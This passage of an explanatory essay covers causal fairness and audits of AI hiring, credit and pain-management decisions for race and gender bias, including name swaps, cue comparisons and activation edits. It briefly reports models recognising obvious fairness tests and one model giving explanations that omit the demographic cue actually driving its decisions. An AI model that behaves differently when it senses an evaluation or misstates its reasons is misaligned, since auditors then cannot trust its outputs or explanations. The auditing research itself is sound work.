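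The people in a dataset may also be unrepresentative. Silva recommends work by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic on how selection distorts causal models of fairness. If only people who would score at least 50 apply to the college, half of the disadvantaged group does not apply, and the average gap among applicants is about 6 points instead of 10. A developer who mistook that gap for the effect of A would add back too few points.

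Silva suggests giving a range of answers when the data do not support a single one. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) does this for COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The method starts from a causal graph and samples many sets of equations and hidden variables that could have produced the data. It then reports the range that contains 95% of the resulting effects.

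The estimated indirect effect of being male on the chance of a high-risk score is between −0.06 and 0.17, so its direction is unclear. For race, the reported direct and indirect effects are exactly zero, and the "spurious" effect is between 0.235 and 0.277. A spurious effect is a difference between groups that comes from common causes of the attribute and the score, such as where people were born.

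The zero effects of race on the score are assumptions, because the graph contains no causal path from race to the score. Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, but they analyse only one graph for each attribute. If being Black makes police more likely to arrest someone, and arrests raise the score, the graph is wrong and the effect may not be zero. They also interpret the spurious effect as how much risk scores would rise if people who are not African American had been African American. On their graph, changing anyone's race would not change the score, so the spurious effect is just the observed gap of 0.254 between the groups.

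Their ranges cover uncertainty about the equations and hidden variables behind one graph, and uncertainty from the limited number of defendants, but not uncertainty about what "had he been African American" means. More data would not settle that meaning, just as more data on total cholesterol would not give it a single effect on the heart. In the college example, the four answers of 52, 56, 58 and 62 differ even though every number in the model is known exactly.

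### Conditions instead of attributes

Some researchers would rather study the conditions in which people live. Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, define a social determinant as a variable that meets three conditions:

- It describes a context, such as a neighbourhood or institution, and everyone in that context shares its value.
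- Social forces, such as public investment, do much to explain why it varies between contexts.
- If it summarises a group of people, the boundaries of the group do not depend on the characteristics of those people.

School funding per pupil in a postal district qualifies. An applicant's race does not, because it belongs to an individual, and a postcode does not, because it is only a label. Tang and colleagues write that "one cannot improve a zip code", but one can improve the schools or air quality in it.

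They argue that an arrow from race to education often stands for neighbourhood wealth or access to good schools. Someone who then calculates the effect of race changes race in the model rather than those conditions. In the college example, changing A adds 10 points, but a government could not tell from that result what to spend money on. Changing school funding adds 6 points, and a legislature could make that change.

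Tang and colleagues also show how much people of the same race and sex can differ. In California census data, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. The areas may not have caused the difference, since people with little money tend to live where housing is cheap.

Social determinants can be ambiguous too. A school could spend extra money on teachers or on a sports hall, with different effects on exam results. Tang and colleagues also count the racial composition of a postal district as a social determinant. That composition could change because Black families move in or because white families move out, and the two changes might affect the schools very differently.

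Social determinants cannot replace race in every inquiry. If a recruiter rejects all Black applicants, equal school funding will not get any of them hired, and a study that compares only school districts might never detect the discrimination. Replacing race with social determinants works best for policy questions, where someone has to choose which condition to change.

### Claims that need no intervention on race

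Many claims about fairness only compare what happened to different groups. To test for demographic parity, an auditor compares the proportion of each group that gets a favourable prediction. To test for equality of opportunity, she compares these proportions among people who turned out to have the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who repaid their loans. For both tests, she needs to know how the data record race, but not what would have happened if a person's race had been different.

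The best-known criticism of COMPAS is of this kind. As Rho and colleagues report, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had wrongly rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low-risk. These figures would still be correct if Holland were right that race cannot be a cause.

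Such measures can conflict when groups differ in how often they reoffend. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 defendants, and 500 in the first and 200 in the second reoffend. In both groups, a program flags 70% of those who reoffend, and 70% of the people it flags reoffend. It then wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people in the first group who don't reoffend, or 30%, but only 60 of the 800 in the second, or 7.5%.

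A gap in error rates does not show how race is connected to the errors. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two causal models can produce exactly the same data on race, features, outcomes and predictions, even though race affects the predictions only through an acceptable variable in one model and by other routes in the other. No statistic calculated from those data could tell the two models apart.

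Error rates also depend on how the data record outcomes. Madras and colleagues discuss research on predictive policing by Lum and Isaac, who point out that police records count drug arrests, not drug crimes. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a Black defendant who commits another drug offence is more likely to be recorded as having reoffended than a white defendant who does the same. An auditor would then detect a larger share of the program's mistaken low-risk ratings for Black defendants than for white defendants. This would distort the comparison of error rates, even though that comparison involves no causal claim about race.

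## What is changed when an AI system is audited with altered names and attributes

An auditor can run an AI system on a file, change one string of text and run it again. Unlike someone who studies a human recruiter, she then observes both potential outcomes, so the effect of the string on the output is well-defined and easy to measure. Whether that effect can be attributed to race or gender depends on whether the string conveys race or gender to the system and on what else it conveys.

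Most recent audits test large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer prompts written in ordinary language. These models usually pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, a model always picks the word it rates most probable, so its answers are nearly repeatable.

### Small gaps in simple prompts

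In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American jobs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. At temperature zero, each model answered yes or no to whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, accepted candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4 mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap. In a similar test of gender with 48,048 pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

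Because both candidates in a pair went through the same model, the data also show which decisions changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference between these counts, divided by the total of 24,024 pairs, gives the gap of 2.12 points. An average near zero can hide many such changes. GPT-5.4 mini's gap was 0.14 points, but every newer model gave the two candidates different answers in at least 547 pairs, or 2.3%. Some of these decisions might have changed if the auditor had replaced one white name with another, such as Greg with Todd, so they may not all reflect race.

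Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They altered only the names in job applications, credit files and descriptions of emergency patients, and asked the models to rate the people described, rank them or make a yes-or-no decision about them. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons by race and gender showed a significant difference. The models shortlisted 56% of job applications overall, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. Coming first in a list of four moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of any group of names.

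An obvious audit may also produce unusual behaviour. When the four applications in a list were identical apart from names of different races, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so these results don't show that they were hiding a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore took their ranking results from disguised lists, in which the applications differed in quality and each race appeared equally often at every quality level. When asked about these lists, the models mentioned a test only 2% of the time.

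Medical audits that make many comparisons can find differences by chance. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, collected 58,080 responses from 17 models in 24 configurations, some with step-by-step reasoning and some without. Each prompt described a patient in pain and either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the whole study. Six were significant after correcting within each configuration, and all six involved stated race and favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered an opioid to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

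They also reran identical prompts with a new random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Among prompts that stated race and sex, Ministral 3's decision about a strong opioid changed in 17.1% of these reruns. When the patient's race or sex changed as well as the seed, the decision changed in 18.8%. Without the first figure, an auditor might think that race or sex had altered nearly one decision in five.

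The study was more precise about pain ratings than about treatment. On 50 published cases, it could rule out average differences of more than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. For offers of opioids, it could rule out only differences of more than about 16 percentage points, and a difference of that size would matter a great deal to patients.

### Cues that disagree

An audit that alters a name may not test the same thing as one that states a person's race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four cues using 14.8 million prompts and three models (GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). They chose questions whose right answer didn't depend on the user's race or gender: whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request or whether someone was breaking the law.

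The first cue was a note giving the user's name, and the second was a note stating the user's race and gender. The third was a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, so that "I have had" became "I done had". The fourth was an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group.

In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced clear racial gaps in opposite directions, and the same was true of gender. In 32% of cases, an auditor who used a single cue would have found a racial gap in the opposite direction from the one most cues produced. The way a prompt signalled race also affected the answers more than which race it signalled. The changes in answers had an average correlation of 0.98 between black and white versions of the same cue, but 0.66 between different cues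 for the same race.

"Make the user Black" is an ambiguous manipulation, like "raise total cholesterol", because the audit's result depends on whether the auditor signals race with a name, a label or a dialect.

One reason for the disagreement is that models recognise some cues more readily than others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race from prompts with Black cues, the proportion of "Black" answers varied greatly:

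| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Name | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

If an AI system often fails to recognise race from a cue such as a name, the effect of race can look small, as it can when human employers miss what a name implies. But this failure can't explain why one cue raises approvals and another lowers them, unless recognising race has opposite effects in different prompts.

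Cues also differ in what else they change. Dialect alters a question's grammar and vocabulary, and an earlier conversation adds length and new topics. OLMo 2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect shifted its answers by 4% to 8%, more than it shifted the other two models' answers. For OLMo 2, dialect looks like a fat-handed intervention on perceived race, one that affects the answer by another route. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model's stated guess may not reveal everything that influences its answer.

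Some apparent disagreements between cues may be due to chance. In the pain study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without reasoning rated Black men's pain 0.147 points higher than white men's when the prompt stated race, and 0.140 points higher when it gave only a name. Only the first difference was significant after correction, though the two are almost the same size. In other cases the type of cue does seem to matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), for example, tested six models on recruitment and identified the stated demographic label as the main cause of the gaps it found.

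### Adding a careers page

Simple prompts leave out much of what an employer would include. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added names suggesting race and gender to real résumés and asked models to screen them. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate. With short prompts, the race and gender gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added to the prompts a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page.

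With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity on Meta's page, which seemed a likely cause, left gaps of about the same size.

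Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap for the three commercial models, but it returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one test, changing the demographic cue changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. An auditor therefore can't rely on the stated reasons and has to rerun the résumés with the cue changed.

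The effect of changing a name is well-defined for each complete prompt, but it may differ from one prompt to another. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their results don't show whether the same five models would treat candidates equally if a careers page were attached.

Karvonen and Marks also replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, did better than those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The gap was in the same direction as the one found with names, but a college also signals prestige and region. The researchers then looked inside the models to find out whether race was the common factor.

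### Editing race inside a model

As a language model processes a prompt, it represents the text at each layer as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can average the activations for prompts about Black people, do the same for prompts about white people and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction associated with race. Karvonen and Marks rescaled this difference and then moved every applicant to the midpoint between the two groups along the direction:

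v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here v is the original list of numbers, u is the direction scaled to length 1, ⟨v, u⟩ is the applicant's position along u, and b is the midpoint.

In an invented example, a model stores only two numbers per applicant, and the race direction is (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, Black applicants average 11 and white applicants average 7, so the midpoint is 9. A Black applicant with activations (5, 10) is at (0.6 × 5) + (0.8 × 10) = 11. The edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from her activations, which changes them to (3.8, 8.4) and moves her to the midpoint.

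If the second number also depends on how experienced she seems, the edit lowers it from 10 to 8.4 for her and would raise it by 1.6 for a white applicant at position 7. An edit can therefore equalise two groups' positions on race while changing how qualified they appear. This is a real possibility, since *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that pushing models along an "expertise" direction noticeably changed their hiring decisions.

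Karvonen and Marks applied their edit to four models whose weights are public. It reduced gaps of up to 11 points to less than 1 point in most cases, and always to less than 2.5. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. The edit also shrank the gap between candidates from different colleges, even though the researchers had found the direction using separate invented scenarios that didn't mention those colleges. This is good evidence that names and colleges affected decisions partly through something they share, which may be race or may include other associations common to Black names and Black colleges.

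The study divided people only into Black and white, and into male and female. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that models spread racial and ethnic information across many internal units and represent it as several distinct facets, so a single direction may miss some of it.

Several checks would help to show that an edit changed race and nothing else:

- A new classifier, trained on the edited activations, can't recover the person's race but can still recover information the task needs. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses tests of this kind.
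- An equally large change in a random direction, or in the direction of a different concept, doesn't have the same effect. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) applies both controls to other biases in models that grade text.
- Copying the race component from one applicant to another has the same effect on the decision as changing the name.
- The edit still works when the prompt has a different layout or signals race in a different way.

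Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tried several of these checks on Gemma 2B, a small model that favoured white and Asian names in invented university applications. They searched for a part of its activations that behaved like race. Copying this part between applicants gave the same decision as changing the name up to 85% of the time. Replacing it with its average across all races cut their measure of bias by 58%. Removing a random part of the same size made the model reject every applicant.

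However, the "race" part took up 500 of the 2,048 dimensions at that layer, so it could encode much besides race. When the researchers presented the applicant's profile as a bulleted list, the edit that had worked before reduced the average acceptance rate from 41% to under 4%. An edit that changed only race should not have made the model reject nearly every applicant.

Other researchers add racial information instead of removing it. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in names to Gemma 3 12B. The model approved 27.27% of those with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. They then took 32 approved applications with white names and pushed the model's activations towards those for Black names. At the strongest setting, nearly all the approvals became denials. Pushing the activations for denied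 applications with Black names towards those for white names rarely produced an approval.

The paper concludes that fair outputs can hide a bias that could still change decisions. But the strongest push was 40 times the average difference between Black and white names, so it doesn't show that the model uses race in ordinary decisions. In a comparison test, pushes based on differences between names of the same race had much less effect, but those differences were much smaller, so multiplying them by 40 gave a weaker push. A random push of equal size would be a better control.

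Researchers also have to decide which two records to compare when they look for a race direction. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) studies a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The researchers found one direction by changing only the race field. For another, they also used a language model to change any other traits that it classified as dependent on race.

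For predictions of urinary infections in young children, the race-only direction reduced the effect of race on the predicted probability by 0.154, but accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points. The other direction reduced the effect by 0.021 and left accuracy unchanged. These figures come from different sets of records, so they don't show which direction is better. On data about reoffending, the race-only direction increased the effect by 0.165 at the chosen strength. Both datasets recorded race as Black or not Black. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may carry information unrelated to race.

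### From a name to discrimination

An auditor who swaps names can make claims of increasing strength, each of which requires more than the one before:

1. *The output for this file depends on this name.* She must have used the same model and settings for both runs, and the difference must be larger than rerunning the unchanged file would produce.

2. *The output depends on whether the name is typical of Black or white people.* The names she tested must represent others in their group. In part of the pain study, Gemma 3 rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's on average, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. Had Young and Matthews used only Greg, they might have mistaken a quirk of one name for an effect of race or sex. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit of résumé screening, keeps to claims about names and uses racial labels only as shorthand for the signals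 they send.

3. *The output depends on the race that the name signals.* The system must associate the names with race, and they must not affect its output separately through class, age or foreignness. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure whether their models connected the names with race, so some models may have shown no gap because they missed the signal.

4. *The output depends on race, however the file signals it.* Labels, dialect, colleges and other cues must have roughly the same effect as names. The three models that Tonneau and colleagues tested failed this condition, so an auditor should normally say which cue she used.

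5. *The system treats real applicants differently because of race.* The audit's prompts and settings must match those in use, real files must contain similar cues, and the employer must act on the output. Settings can matter a great deal. In the pain study, the share of responses recommending a high opioid dose for the same white male patients ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

6. *The system discriminates by race.* The auditor also needs a standard for which applicants deserve equal treatment. By changing only the name, she has chosen an all-else-equal comparison from the family that Leavitt describes. Gao and colleagues hold that a gap in either direction violates equal treatment. Someone who thinks the same record shows more ability when a Black applicant had to overcome greater obstacles might accept a gap in that applicant's favour. The standard also affects what a finding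 of no gap can prove. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. If software ignores names but marks down graduates of mostly Black colleges or women with career breaks, swapping names will never reveal it.
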